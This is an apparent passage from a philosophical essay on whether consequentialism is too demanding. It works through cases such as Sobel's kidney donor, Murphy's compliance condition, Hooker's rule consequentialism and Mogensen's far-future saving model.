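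Portmore also assumes that morality can require people to do only what they have decisive reason to do, all things considered. Singer describes Helen, who accepts that morality permits her to keep only enough for her basic needs, but who spends money on hiking holidays and doesn't think this irrational. *The Division of Normativity and a Defence of Demanding Moral Theories* defends this position, treating morality as one source of reasons among several, along with prudence and friendship. So the donor could have a moral duty to give and still have most reason, overall, to write her book. Portmore objects that nobody is morally to blame for doing what they had sufficient reason to do. The reply is that blame divides in the same way, so an act can deserve moral blame and still be sensible overall. This makes a very demanding morality easier to live with, but writing the book would still be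 morally wrong, and the donor would have to decide how much that mattered to her.

### Weights that rise with the stakes

Scheffler lets agents give their own interests the same extra weight whether they face a headache or the loss of both legs. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* offers an improved prerogative without this fixed weight, and several later philosophers let the weight grow with what the agent stands to lose. In the encyclopedia's example, someone may refuse to put up with a headache only if others would gain less than five times as much, but may refuse to lose her legs or her life if they would gain less than twenty or thirty times as much. For a few very large costs, such as being tortured to death, perhaps no benefit to others would be great enough to require the sacrifice.

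This suits the donor, because it treats the book differently from her small comforts. If giving up the book is a large enough loss to get a weight of twenty, she may go to the residence even when finishing the book is worth only 2 units to her. A new coat gets a weight of five, so she should probably give away the money she would spend on it.

But the result depends on how we divide up her choices. Suppose she lives on $20,000 and considers each dollar separately. Each is a small cost with a weight of five, so she must go on giving until she has $5,000 left. If she instead considers the whole $15,000 at once, she would lose 1.39 units. If a loss of that size has a weight of 15, it counts as 21 units against the 15 that others would gain, and she may refuse. It can't matter morally whether she writes one cheque or 15,000, so the weight has to depend on her total sacrifice, as it does in Pummer's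 answer to the series of ponds.

### Has anyone justified the permission?

Kagan doesn't think that better formulas will solve the problem. In *Précis of The limits of morality*, Kagan (1991) says that his 1989 book argues against two beliefs: that there are limits to the sacrifices morality can require, and that some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good. He challenges the first by pointing out that everyone accepts a reason to promote the good, then asking what could justify ever doing less. In his 1984 essay, he found no adequate answer in Heyd, Nagel or Scheffler, and suggested that we may have to conclude that "it is not consequentialism, but our intuition, that is in error".

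Kagan's criticism of Scheffler's rationale is partly convincing. Scheffler observes that people don't naturally act from an impartial point of view, and responds by freeing them from the duty to do so. Kagan asks why this is a rational response. We can't declare an act permissible merely because people will do it anyway, since that would excuse complete selfishness too. And if the aim is to respect the independence of the personal point of view, a limited permission only partly does so, because the donor will usually give her book even more weight than the permission allows.

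Kagan suggests that a defender might argue instead that nobody can have a duty she can't bring herself to act on. White objects that people's willingness to make a sacrifice often depends on whether they already believe it's their duty, and also on their upbringing and society, which might be at fault. If the donor's friends all gave away half their income, she would probably find it much easier to do the same.

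Other philosophers have tried to base the permission on something about the donor herself. One argument is that her body, time and money wouldn't really be hers if she had to give them up whenever others would gain slightly more. This has some force, because under the maximising duty she would have no more say over how to use them than a trustee has. But although owning something usually means that others may not take it, it doesn't follow that the owner may always keep it. If I own the only boat on a lake, you may not steal it, but I still ought to row out to a drowning swimmer. Kagan similarly argues against Heyd that even if it would be unjust for society to force a person to make a sacrifice, she could still have a duty to make it.

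Another argument appeals to autonomy. It's good for people to be able to choose among many permissible options, and a duty to do the best usually leaves only one. The argument seems especially plausible for choices that shape a whole life, such as whether to become a writer. However, poverty leaves people with very few options. If the aim is for people to direct their own lives, the donor could probably do more for it by giving the $40,000 than by writing. To defend keeping the money, she needs to say that she has a special claim to direct her own life, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

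A third argument is that the donor matters in her own right, and would be a mere means to the general good if she always had to promote it. Consequentialists will reply that her welfare counts as much as anyone's, but someone could count it equally and still treat her as an instrument whenever that made the total higher. But the people who would have received the money also matter in their own right. If mattering in this way permits the donor to refuse, it isn't clear why it doesn't also give them a claim on her help.

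Kagan is probably right that nobody has derived the permission to keep money for our own projects from anything deeper that a sceptic would have to accept, but it doesn't follow that we should give it up. The case for a duty to help also relies on what people believe about the drowning child, and a defender of the permission can ask why those beliefs should count as evidence if beliefs about the permission don't. Kagan could reply that we have a motive to believe in the permission, since it lets us keep our money. That is a reason for caution, but many people would also say that a stranger may finish her book, even though they gain nothing by it.

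Most philosophers do keep the permission. Berkey (2012), in *Against Moderate Morality*, calls the opposing view extremism about demands and notes that it has few supporters, although Singer, Kagan, Unger and G. A. Cohen defend it. But without a deeper justification for the permission, moderates have no way to choose how much extra weight the donor may give her own project. Whether she may spend a year on the book when the money would otherwise save children depends on whether that weight is ten or 220, and neither her ownership of her time nor her status as an end in herself determines which is right.

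## Joe's kidney

A moderate who lets the donor keep her money for a book assumes that a loss to her matters in a way that an equal loss to someone else does not. In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007), David Sobel argues that the demandingness objection always relies on this assumption and so can't justify it.

### Sally's complaint

In Sobel's example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. She would gain more than he would lose, so maximising consequentialism requires him to give her one. Many people think this is too demanding and that a reasonable morality would let Joe refuse.

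Sally could complain about the reasonable morality. It lets Joe keep his kidney, so she will die, which is worse than living with one kidney. To use invented numbers, Joe might lose 10 units of welfare by giving, while Sally would lose 100 if he refused. If a theory is too demanding when it leaves somebody with too large a loss, Sally has a much better case than Joe.

Hardly anyone raises the objection on Sally's behalf. To explain why it is Joe's objection rather than Sally's, a critic has to say that a loss a theory requires matters more than an equal loss it merely allows. Consequentialism implies that the two matter equally, so the critic must already have rejected consequentialism before Joe's complaint looks stronger than Sally's. The size of Joe's sacrifice therefore can't be the basic reason for rejecting it. Sobel concludes that we should reject consequentialism "independently of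 the Objection or not at all".

This doesn't show that Joe must give Sally his kidney. Sobel allows that the burdens a theory requires may matter more than those it permits, and that the feeling that too much is demanded of Joe may point to a real fault in the theory. He denies only that excessive demands are a further fault. If there is a good argument that causing harm is worse than allowing it, a theory on which people are equally responsible for both will be too demanding as a result.

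The same reasoning applies to money. In one version of Mulgan's story, Affluent has already given a lot to charity and spends what she has left on theatre tickets. Critics think this is permissible, even though the people she could have helped lose far more than an evening out. Satisficing consequentialism, which requires only a good enough outcome, also seems less demanding than maximising consequentialism only if we consider just the helper. Whenever it permits her to avoid a sacrifice, someone else misses out on a larger benefit.

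Kagan and Liam Murphy had already noticed something similar about harm. Sally may not kidnap Joe and take his kidney, though she will die without it, and people who sympathise with Joe expect her to obey this rule. Murphy inferred that complaints about the duty to help must be "parasitic on some different and unrelated ground". Sobel agrees, but is surprised that both men still measured a theory's demands without counting what happens to people who don't get help.

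### Other ways of measuring

Critics might compare sacrifices over a whole lifetime. Sobel accepts that obeying consequentialism requires far more sacrifice from a well-off person than obeying ordinary morality, because avoiding killing people usually takes little sacrifice, while saving everyone you can takes a lot. But if everyone obeyed, the average person would do at least as well under maximising consequentialism as under any other theory. Critics can still object to the sacrifices that obeying requires, but only by setting aside the losses people suffer when others have no duty to help them.

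Suppose a town has 1,000 people, and that each year the kidneys of ten of them fail and ten others must each donate one. With the same invented numbers, each person has a 1 per cent chance of losing 10 units by donating and a 1 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 100 by receiving a kidney. On average, the duty takes 0.1 units from each person and saves them 1. Calling it too demanding would be like complaining about a tax code without counting the benefits it pays for, a comparison Sobel makes. In the actual world, few people give kidneys to strangers, so if Joe gave one, a stranger probably wouldn't do the same for him if he needed it.

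Other critics object that consequentialism makes demands on us all the time. Sobel imagines them asking for an occasional "Morality Reduced Weekend". But Sally and people with malaria are still ill at weekends.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism requires principles that no individual could reasonably reject, so small benefits to many people don't simply add up to outweigh a great loss to one. This explains why nobody should have to die to prevent millions of headaches. But Sally has more to lose than Joe, so if we compare individual losses, we should side with her.

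We could use the word "demand" only for what a theory requires, but we would still need to know why demands in this narrow sense matter more than other costs.

### A duty addressed to Joe

Thomas Hurka, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that Joe's costs are the relevant ones because the duty applies to Joe. If we also counted the losses of the people he might have helped, we would get something like impartial consequentialism. Hurka also denies that complaints about demandingness always depend on the difference between causing harm and allowing it. A ban on killing can require you to allow your own death, and some people find that too demanding in some cases.

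This is a good answer to the charge that the demandingness objection merely repeats the complaint that consequentialism permits killing. Ross's theory also supports this answer, since it treats harming as worse than failing to help, yet requires Joe to give up his kidney unless some other duty exempts him. So a critic must also claim that the burden on the person who must act carries extra weight.

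But this extra claim is the permission that Scheffler and others have tried to justify. Sobel can say that Hurka has explained what the objection is about, but that we still need a reason to accept it. If so, the objection adds no argument for the permission, although people's reaction to Joe's case may still be evidence for it.

Joe may be permitted to refuse because he has a claim over his own body, as some defenders of the permission believe. But that claim, like the size of his loss, can't fully explain the permission. If Sally needed only a lock of his hair, he would be wrong to refuse, although his hair is as much a part of him as his kidney. And if his claim over his body is the main reason he may refuse, we can infer less from his case about Affluent, because her theatre tickets aren't part of her.

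### Which costs count

Sobel returned to the subject in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection* (2020), which begins with the strongest case he can find for the other side. Harriet Tubman escaped from slavery and went back to Maryland between 13 and 19 times, rescuing between 70 and 300 people. An old head injury gave her seizures and sudden attacks of sleep, and her pursuers had posted rewards for her capture. She later worked as a spy and a nurse for the Union army, and died almost penniless in a home for the poor that she had founded.

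Tubman could probably have made one more trip. If so, she did not always do the most good she could, and maximising consequentialism implies that she sometimes acted wrongly. Sobel thinks it would be outrageous to call her selfish. Consequentialists can agree, since blaming her would do no good, but they can't say it was always permissible for her to rest more than her work required.

Sobel still thinks that critics must say which losses count as especially demanding, and why. They could count only what people lose by voluntarily doing their duty. This would explain why we sympathise with the person asked for a kidney, but it implies that a morality that told us to seize each other's kidneys would demand less than one that told us to give up our own, because nobody would have to volunteer. The morality of seizing kidneys would plainly be worse. Besides, someone who freely promises to help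 a dozen people gives up just as much by keeping her word as she would by helping them without having promised, yet she can't complain that morality is too demanding.

Critics could instead count every cost that a theory requires, including the loss to Joe if other people must take his kidney by force. This avoids the strange result but leaves out costs that a theory merely permits, such as Sally's death. Sobel thinks this applies the distinction between causing and allowing to theories instead of people.

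Fiona Woollard offers a better reason for focusing on Joe. She suggests that morality should be something we can generally expect people to choose to follow, and Joe is the one who has to choose. Sobel answers that what we can expect depends on what reasons people have. If Joe has a strong reason to help a person in desperate need, we can reasonably expect him to help. Sally has to choose too, and we expect her not to steal the kidney even though she will die without it. To explain this, Woollard's defenders must hold that the reason against taking a kidney is much stronger than the reason against letting someone die. Sobel thinks they are again relying on a separate objection to consequentialism.

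This shows that Woollard's principle isn't enough by itself, but few critics of consequentialism would want it to be. They can say that the ban on harming explains why Sally may not steal, and that what Joe would lose explains why he may refuse. These are separate claims, as Ross's theory shows. The serious gap is in the second, because Woollard's critics can ask why it's unreasonable to expect Joe to lose a kidney to save a life.

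### What a donor gives up

Real donors usually lose less than Joe does in the example. Massie and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in the decade to 2022, about one American donor in 10,000 died within ninety days of the operation, compared with about three in 10,000 in the decade before. The long-term danger is kidney failure. Muzaale and colleagues estimated in 2014 that 90 donors in 10,000 would develop it during their lives, compared with 14 in 10,000 equally healthy people who hadn't donated. A real Sally might survive for years on dialysis, but a transplant typically adds about ten years to a patient's life.

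We can use these figures to estimate the ratio of Sally's gain to Joe's loss. Suppose that Joe has forty years left, that kidney failure would shorten his life by ten years, and that recovering from surgery is as bad as losing three weeks of life.

| | Days of life |
|---|---|
| Joe's risk of dying from the operation | 1.5 |
| Joe's extra risk of kidney failure | 28 |
| Joe's recovery | 21 |
| Joe's total expected loss | about 50 |
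| Sally's gain | about 3,650 |

Sally gains more than seventy times what Joe loses. Even if Joe may give his own interests ten times their impartial weight, he must donate. He may refuse only if the weight is above seventy. The estimate leaves out pain, fear and lost wages, but even if these doubled his loss, a weight of ten would be far too low to permit him to refuse.

Most people nevertheless think that donating to a stranger is optional. In *What We Owe to Ourselves*, Muñoz (2019) lists both giving a kidney and dashing into a burning building as good deeds beyond the call of duty, although the building is presumably far more dangerous. More than 6,000 Americans a year give a kidney while alive, but only a few hundred of them give to a stranger. Perhaps people overestimate the danger of donating. If so, learning the actual risk should weaken the belief that Joe may refuse.

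Or perhaps they care about something besides the danger. Suppose Joe could save Sally by spending seven dull weeks in quarantine with her instead of having surgery. Someone who thinks he may refuse the operation but not the quarantine is relying on Joe's claim over his own body, while someone who thinks he may refuse both must give his interests a weight far higher than ten.

### The guard and the horn

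A critic could drop the comparison between Joe and Sally and argue that some sacrifices are too large for morality to require, whatever they would achieve. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, calls this a cost-based objection. A reasons-based objection instead holds that whether a sacrifice is too large depends on the reason for making it. For example, requiring a man to die so that everyone in the world could have a free latte would be too demanding, but requiring him to die for something more important might not be.

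York argues that objections based on how much a person must sacrifice also count against ordinary morality. Suppose some villagers agree to take turns keeping watch at night. If the guard sees attackers, she must blow a horn, which will draw them towards her and may get her killed. Nearly everyone thinks she has to blow it. She made the agreement, it protected her on other nights, and her neighbours will die if she runs. So ordinary morality sometimes requires people to risk their lives.

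A defender of the cost-based objection can say that we should judge a principle by how much it usually requires people to sacrifice. If attacks are rare, keeping watch requires little sacrifice from nearly everyone. But York asks us to imagine that attackers come every few nights. The duty would then generally require an extreme sacrifice, and the guard still seems to have it.

The defender might reply that the actual world isn't like that. York thinks anyone who uses the objection to show that consequentialism is false can't make this reply. Sidgwick thought people could do little for distant strangers, and in his day news of a famine might take weeks to reach London and grain months to reach the hungry. If that made consequentialism undemanding then, it would be odd to say the theory was true in 1874 and became false once aid agencies could fly in food. So we should judge a theory by what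 it would require in all possible circumstances.

On this test, ordinary morality may be very demanding too. Parents have a duty to look after their children, and for most families in rich countries this doesn't require extreme sacrifice. But it did during the European famine of 1315 to 1317, and it still does for many refugees. York suggests that ordinary morality may seem undemanding to well-off people only because they live in unusually safe times. Consequentialism probably makes extreme demands in more circumstances than ordinary morality does, but nobody can count the possible circumstances. A critic who says that a theory is false once its demands pass some limit has to show that her own theory stays within that limit.

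York's examples have an obvious problem, because the guard made an agreement and parents have special duties to their children. York quotes the philosopher Brad Hooker, who says the familiar objection concerns what people must give up to help strangers. A critic could limit only the duty to help strangers and still expect the guard to blow her horn.

York also describes a worker in a nuclear power plant who must go in during a meltdown to flip a switch, because only he can find it and millions may die if he doesn't. He has a special responsibility too, since he works there. But we can change the story so that only a visitor knows where the switch is. If she must go in as well, there is no fixed limit even on what people owe to strangers. Some people will say she needn't, but they have to say so however many millions would die.

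York concludes that critics should object to the reasons consequentialism gives people for making sacrifices rather than to the size of the sacrifices. This makes the objection easier to defend in general but harder to apply to Joe's case, because ten years of Sally's life is a much better reason than a latte. The critic has to explain why those ten years aren't a good enough reason for Joe to accept an expected loss of about fifty days.

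### Is the reaction evidence?

Many people will still feel sure that Joe may refuse, even if they can't explain why. Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, uses Kagan and Hooker to show how philosophers differ about such feelings. Kagan rejects what he calls dangling distinctions, which we draw in particular cases but can't support with any deeper reason. Hooker thinks that some moral convictions are credible before we have any theory to support them, and that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Sobel's critics must therefore defend the difference between requiring a loss and permitting one if Kagan is right, but may simply start from it if Hooker is.

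Tedesco sides with Kagan because of brain-imaging experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene and others. These compared people's reactions to diverting a runaway trolley towards one person, to save five, with their reactions to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Brain areas involved in emotion were much more active when people thought about the push. Tedesco infers that moral intuitions may be little more than a residue of evolution, and that we should examine them before relying on them.

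The experiments are weak evidence about Joe, since nobody in them had to decide whether to make a sacrifice to help a stranger. It also isn't clear why an emotional reaction should be mistaken. A nurse's horror at seeing a colleague hit a patient is an emotional reaction, and it is correct.

Other philosophers question whether we should rely on the demandingness intuition. Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues that its causes are unreliable, so we aren't justified in trusting it. Berkey (2016), in *The demandingness of morality*, criticises Scheffler and Richard Miller for relying on such intuitions, and concludes that even moderate principles may require much more of well-off people than moderates usually accept.

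Self-interest is the most plausible unreliable cause of the intuition that Joe may refuse, and it would count against that intuition without discrediting the belief that we must save the drowning child. Most people who discuss Joe have two working kidneys and would rather keep both. We could test this explanation by asking people on dialysis, who would benefit from a stricter duty to donate. If they agreed that Joe may refuse, self-interest would be a poor explanation. The test wouldn't be decisive because, as Sobel suggests, people may absorb an outlook that favours the privileged without being privileged themselves. But if critics treat even agreement from people who stand to lose by it as a sign of bias, it's hard to see what evidence could support the intuition.

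Tanyi and Bruder argue that consequentialism is overdemanding if it makes an act obligatory when, intuitively, we don't have decisive reason to do it. On this less common reading, the objection is about the authority of morality. A survey that asked only whether Joe must give his kidney might mix up people who think morality allows him to refuse with people who think he has good reason to put himself first whatever morality requires. Only the first group disagrees with consequentialism about what is right.

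Sobel mentions experiments by Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong which, they claim, suggest that people decide whether an act is wrong before they decide whether it causes harm or merely allows it. If so, people may first feel that Joe needn't give, and only then describe him as merely letting Sally die. That would make it less likely that the feeling comes from the distinction between causing and allowing harm. But Sobel is asking whether the feeling is justified, and the experiments wouldn't show that it is.

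A more general reason for doubt is that, outside ethics, we don't treat the burden of acting on a belief as evidence that it's false. A patient who learns that she needs a year of painful treatment may hope the doctor is wrong, but the pain of the treatment doesn't make the diagnosis less likely to be correct. If Sally's life matters as much as Joe's, it isn't obvious why his duty to save her could never require a large sacrifice.

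One answer is that calling an act wrong is different from making a diagnosis. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall connects moral obligation with what people can hold each other accountable for. On his view, the objection is the worry that consequentialism goes beyond what we can reasonably demand of one another. The burden on Joe would then matter, because it affects whether Sally's family could justly resent him for refusing and whether he ought to feel guilty. A consequentialist can reply that this is a theory of blame, and that Joe might do wrong by refusing even if nobody should hold it against him. If so, Joe's case can't settle the dispute until we know whether an act can be wrong when nobody could fairly blame the person for it.

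## The bystander who will not help

In Sobel's example, nobody but Joe can save Sally. Most people in need could get help from any of millions of others, and most of those others do nothing. Suppose that a man will die unless someone pays $20 for his medicine. You and another bystander both have the money, and the obvious arrangement is to pay $10 each, but the other bystander refuses. (The example comes from the philosopher Victor Tadros, among others.)

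Maximising consequentialism requires you to pay the whole $20, and nearly everyone would agree. But the same reasoning helps make the theory so demanding. The donor with $60,000 a year has to give away $40,000 partly because so many other well-off people give almost nothing. Philosophers call a situation in which many people do not do their part "partial compliance".

### Murphy's compliance condition

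Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that complaints about the size of the demands do little more than affirm the status quo. He objects instead that utilitarianism is unfair to people who comply with it when others don't. He proposes a compliance condition, on which a principle should not demand more of a person who complies than it would if everyone complied. Under this condition, morality can't require sacrifices that would leave her worse off than she could expect to be if everyone did their duty from now on.

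Murphy thinks of beneficence as a project that people carry out together, rather than an aim that each person has alone. Mogensen explains in *Moral demands and the far future* (2020) that, on this view, someone who refuses to help is an agent who still has his duty, unlike a storm or a landslide, to which everyone else simply has to adjust. In 1981, L. J. Cohen gave a more practical reason not to make those who help cover for those who don't. If people accept a rule that requires this, fewer of them will bother to help.

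Murphy doesn't think the maximising duty is unfair in the ordinary sense, because it requires the same of everyone. In *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Horton (2011) replies with the example of Jake, a prisoner who agrees to do extra work for a month in return for extra rations. When the month is over, the warden tells him to work another month, and adds that he is treating all the other prisoners the same way. Jake still has a complaint, because the warden has broken an agreement, and breaking it with everyone doesn't make it fair. Horton thinks a similar rule applies to common tasks, that the burden should be shared by everyone who ought to contribute, not only those who actually contribute. A duty to do other people's shares breaks this rule even if everyone has the duty.

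### A fair share of ending extreme poverty

How much the donor would owe if everyone paid depends on the total cost of the task. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of reducing extreme poverty to 1 per cent of the population by giving people cash, using household surveys from 23 countries where half of the world's poorest people live. Governments don't know exactly what each household lives on, so the estimate assumes that officials would rely on things they can check, such as what a house is made of. This makes the programme 5.5 times as expensive as giving each household exactly what it lacks, but less than a fifth as expensive as paying everyone a basic income.

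Ending extreme poverty worldwide would cost about 0.3 per cent of global GDP, or $318 billion a year, according to Columbia Business School's *Ending extreme poverty may cost less than you think*. Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers, tells people who wonder how much to give to donate 0.3 per cent of their income. Levitt (2026), in *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost*, calculates that this is $135 for an American who earns $45,000.

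That estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the cost of delivering the money and uses a poverty line of $2.15 a day. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* (2026) uses the newer line of $3.00, and in an earlier draft Sahoo and colleagues found that reaching it would cost 1.5 times as much. It also seems wrong to expect the same percentage from people in Malawi as from people in Switzerland. If the richer OECD countries paid for everything, they would need to give about 0.5 per cent of their GDP. On these figures, the donor with $60,000 would owe roughly the following each year.

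| Who pays | To reach $2.15 a day | To reach $3.00 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | $180 | $270 |
| OECD countries only | $300 | $450 |

Even $450 a year is only about a ninetieth of the $40,000 she would otherwise have to give. Over forty years it comes to $18,000, which would save about three lives at GiveWell's estimate for bed nets, compared with about 290 if she gave the full amount.

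But it isn't clear that Murphy's condition gives her such a low figure. It limits her sacrifice to what it would be if everyone complied with the principle, and people who complied with maximising consequentialism wouldn't stop giving once everyone had $3 a day, because a dollar would still be worth about 55 times as much to someone at that level as to her. According to the World Bank, the average person in the world consumes about $22 a day, or $8,000 a year. If everyone gave until no further gift did any good, she might well have to come down to the $20,000 she needs to keep her job, as she does when she gives alone. Transfers on that scale could discourage work or raise prices in poorer countries, so perhaps she could keep more. But she gets the low figure only if the shared task is to end extreme poverty, and anyone who defines the task that way has already given up the duty to do the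 most good.

### Ten dollars short

If both bystanders had paid, you would have lost $10. So Murphy's condition implies that you needn't spend $20, even if the man dies. In Horton's version, Jane and John come upon two drowning children, and each ought to save one. Murphy accepts that if John refuses, Jane has no duty to save the second child.

The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) replies that if you shouldn't have to suffer because of other people's failings, neither should the man who needs the medicine, and he has far more to lose.

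It's also strange that your duty should depend on the presence of someone who does nothing. If you had been alone, there would have been nobody to share the cost with, and under Murphy's condition, morality could have required you to pay the whole $20. Once another bystander arrives and refuses to help, you no longer have to pay, even though the man needs the medicine as much as before.

The condition also leaves some very heavy demands in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if two people are drowning and only you can save them, the condition doesn't exempt you from dying to rescue them. You could be allowed to refuse to spend an extra $10 to save a life, yet you might still be required to die. Murphy needn't regard this as an objection, since he wasn't trying to limit the size of sacrifices. But his condition can't be what most people want when they complain that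 consequentialism is too demanding.

Horton suggests treating unfairness as one consideration to weigh against others. Saving the second child takes little from Jane, so the unfairness is slight and the child's life easily outweighs it. If saving the child took much more from her, the unfairness would be worse and might justify her in refusing. This gives the right answer when the sacrifice is small, but it probably won't help the donor much. When the donor is down to $20,000, a dollar is worth 20 times as much to a recipient as to her. For unfairness to justify keeping that dollar, it would have to multiply the weight of her loss by more than 20, which is a lot of weight to give to other people's failure to donate.

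*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* argues that you must pay the $20, but that by refusing, the other bystander wrongs both the man he fails to help and you, through "burden dumping". The article extends this to duties that let people choose which causes to support, so that someone who supports none dumps burdens on everyone whose efforts he could have joined. This seems a better account of the unfairness than Murphy's. You may resent the other bystander, and perhaps demand $10 from him afterwards, but that doesn't excuse letting the man die.

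### Rules for nearly everyone

Rule consequentialism also starts from what would happen if most people did their part. Brad Hooker's version, set out in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), compares sets of moral rules by what would happen if about 90 per cent of people internalised them, meaning that they came to accept the rules and feel bound by them. An act is right if the set with the best results requires or permits it.

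This differs from Railton's view, on which good rules may lead people to do what is objectively wrong. For Hooker, the best rules determine what is objectively right. If those rules let people put their families first, Juan does nothing wrong by visiting Linda. The rules would almost certainly also ban killing and lying, so killing the rich uncle would be wrong.

The theory lowers the demand to give in two ways. If nine people in ten contribute, each of them can give less. Hooker also counts the cost of getting people to accept the rules, and he has ordinary people in mind, who care most about themselves and those close to them. A rule fit for saints might take enormous effort to teach, and people who accepted it might be miserable. With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this:

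| Rule that 90 per cent accept | Good done by the gifts | Cost of teaching the rule and living by it | Net good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 1 per cent | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Give 10 per cent | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| Give 50 per cent | 190 | 150 | 40 |

Here the best code requires people to give 10 per cent, and a person who gives that much does nothing wrong by keeping the rest.

Hooker's code would also require you to pay the $20, because it includes a rule that people must prevent disasters even when this means doing more than usual. But every donation to a malaria charity helps to prevent a disaster for somebody, so without a limit this rule would bring back the extreme demand. Hooker limits it by adding up a person's sacrifices over time. She must help people in great need even if her total sacrifice becomes significant, but she needn't treat each new case as if she had given nothing before. This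 would eventually let Lisa walk past a pond, though "significant" is too vague to settle which one.

Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, argues that "disaster" can't mean the same thing in every case where we could save a life. If we distinguish several kinds of case, we can avoid both excessive demands and implausible limits on the duty to help, but it is difficult to do this without drawing arbitrary lines.

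Hooker's choice of 90 per cent has a similar problem. Suppose the best code requires people to raise 0.3 per cent of world income for the poor, and that those who accept it have average incomes. If 90 per cent of people accept it, each of them must give 0.33 per cent of their income. If 10 per cent accept it, each must give 3 per cent, and if only 1 per cent do, each must give 30 per cent. One reason not to choose 100 per cent is that a code for a world without wrongdoers might contain no useful rules for dealing with them. But it's hard to see why 90 is better than 80 or 95, or why a donor's duty should depend on which figure we choose.

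What the code demands should presumably depend more on how many people actually accept it. A code designed for a world where most people give may ask too little in a world where few do, and the disaster rule then has to make up the difference. The code may also be stricter than Hooker expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that people would do more good by obeying a demanding rule 30 per cent of the time than by obeying an easier one 80 per cent of the time. At those rates, someone earning $60,000 a year would give an average of $9,000 a year under a 50 per cent rule, but only $4,800 under a 10 per cent rule.

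In 2001 Mulgan argued that collective theories such as rule consequentialism tend to either contradict themselves or have implausible results. He proposed using different principles for two areas of life, one concerned with people's basic needs and the other with the goals they pursue alongside one another. He later developed his own rule theory, on which the best moral outlook is the one that would be best to teach the next generation.

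### Can people learn to be impartial?

Hooker's and Mulgan's theories both avoid extreme demands by relying on what ordinary people can learn. In the 2025 article, Sauchelli gives three reasons to doubt that this works.

One difficulty applies mainly to Mulgan, who wants the best outlook to be justifiable to people in "broken futures", for example one where climate change has made food and water scarce. Those people would hardly accept that we were entitled to the luxuries that helped to cause the shortage. So Mulgan's outlook might require the present generation to make large sacrifices after all.

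Sauchelli's second reason is that people may be easier to teach than Hooker and Mulgan assume. Buddhist novices learn that there is no enduring self, which can support a more impartial ethics. Societies have also persuaded their members to perform human sacrifices, burn witches and carry out suicide attacks, and it isn't clear that this took much effort. If impartiality is fairly easy to teach, the best code may be a demanding one. This is a fair challenge, but the examples don't fully support it. Most of the atrocities relied on loyalty to a group or fear of outsiders, and Buddhist monks and nuns are a small minority with an organised community to support them. It may be much harder to get 90 per cent of people to care about strangers nearly as much as about their own children.

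The last reason is about explanation. Suppose someone spends fifteen minutes counting the blades of grass on his lawn when he could be helping his neighbours, and the best code permits this because it would be too hard to teach people not to do it. Sauchelli objects that this is an odd explanation of why it's permissible. People may find a rule hard to learn for many accidental reasons, and it isn't obvious that these should affect what is right.

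Sauchelli considers counting only difficulties that come from human nature, meaning the traits people typically have because of how our species evolved. It seems less arbitrary to make allowances for a parent's attachment to her children than for a passing fashion. But some people are violent by nature, and a code shouldn't go easier on them because of it, so we would still need a way to choose which traits count. Sauchelli (2024), in *Acceptance-based or teaching-based rule consequentialism*, also concludes that versions based on teaching, like Mulgan's, are no better than versions based on acceptance.

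Hooker could answer that a rule consequentialist needn't explain each permission separately. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour may be justified although nobody can explain what is wrong with driving at 31. This answer works well for rules that we have to make simple, but less well for the grass-counter, because we want to know whether he owes his neighbours anything, and the cost of teaching him seems to have little to do with that. Sauchelli doesn't think that being demanding makes rule consequentialism much less plausible, and suspects that the risks facing future generations call for a more demanding morality anyway.

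### When everyone helps

Murphy and Hooker suggest that if nearly everyone helped, each person could do less. Miklos and Tanyi (2025), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, offer a related solution, in which institutions take over the consequentialist's burden and individuals only have to set up and maintain those institutions, except on special occasions. A tax, for example, would collect $10 from the other bystander whether or not he wanted to give it. Mogensen argues that full compliance wouldn't let each person do less if we also count people who will live in the far future.

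If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be 10^16 human lives to come. If the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. People who see no value in adding happy lives may still want to prevent miserable ones. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills small children after terrible suffering, affects about one American newborn in 320,000. At that rate, 10^16 lives would include more than 30 billion cases.

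To show how demands can stay high when everyone complies, Mogensen uses an economic model that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928. Every generation is the same size, and everyone within a generation is equally well off. People consume part of their wealth and invest the rest at a rate of return *r*, and each period carries a small chance *δ* that humanity dies out. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption, as in the donor's case, the best share of output to save is about (*r* − *δ*)/*r*. With a return of 4 per cent and an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, people should save 97.5 per cent of what they produce and live on the rest, even though nobody is poor and everyone does their part.

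The demand is so high because everyone complies. Saving does so much good only because later generations keep investing what they inherit. If our children were going to spend it all, we would have much less reason to save. Getting humanity safely through this century is also more valuable if our descendants will be careful. Murphy's condition sets the limit at what full compliance would require, so it does not reduce the demand here.

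Neither Murphy's argument nor Cohen's supports relief on the ground that earlier generations saved too little. Murphy's condition considers only compliance from now on. The other bystander can still pay his $10, but the dead can no longer do their duty, so Murphy's reason for the condition doesn't extend to them. Cohen's reason doesn't either, since nobody can encourage the dead to shirk.

Scheffler's prerogative, which lets you give your own interests extra weight, does no better. Suppose you could reduce the risk of extinction by slightly more than a millionth of a percentage point by giving up your life. You could refuse only if you counted your life as worth more than a hundred million strangers' lives. With less cautious estimates of how many people there could be, the weight would have to be above 10^20. With that weight, you could also refuse to take a risk of death smaller than that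 of driving to the supermarket, even if taking it would certainly save billions of people.

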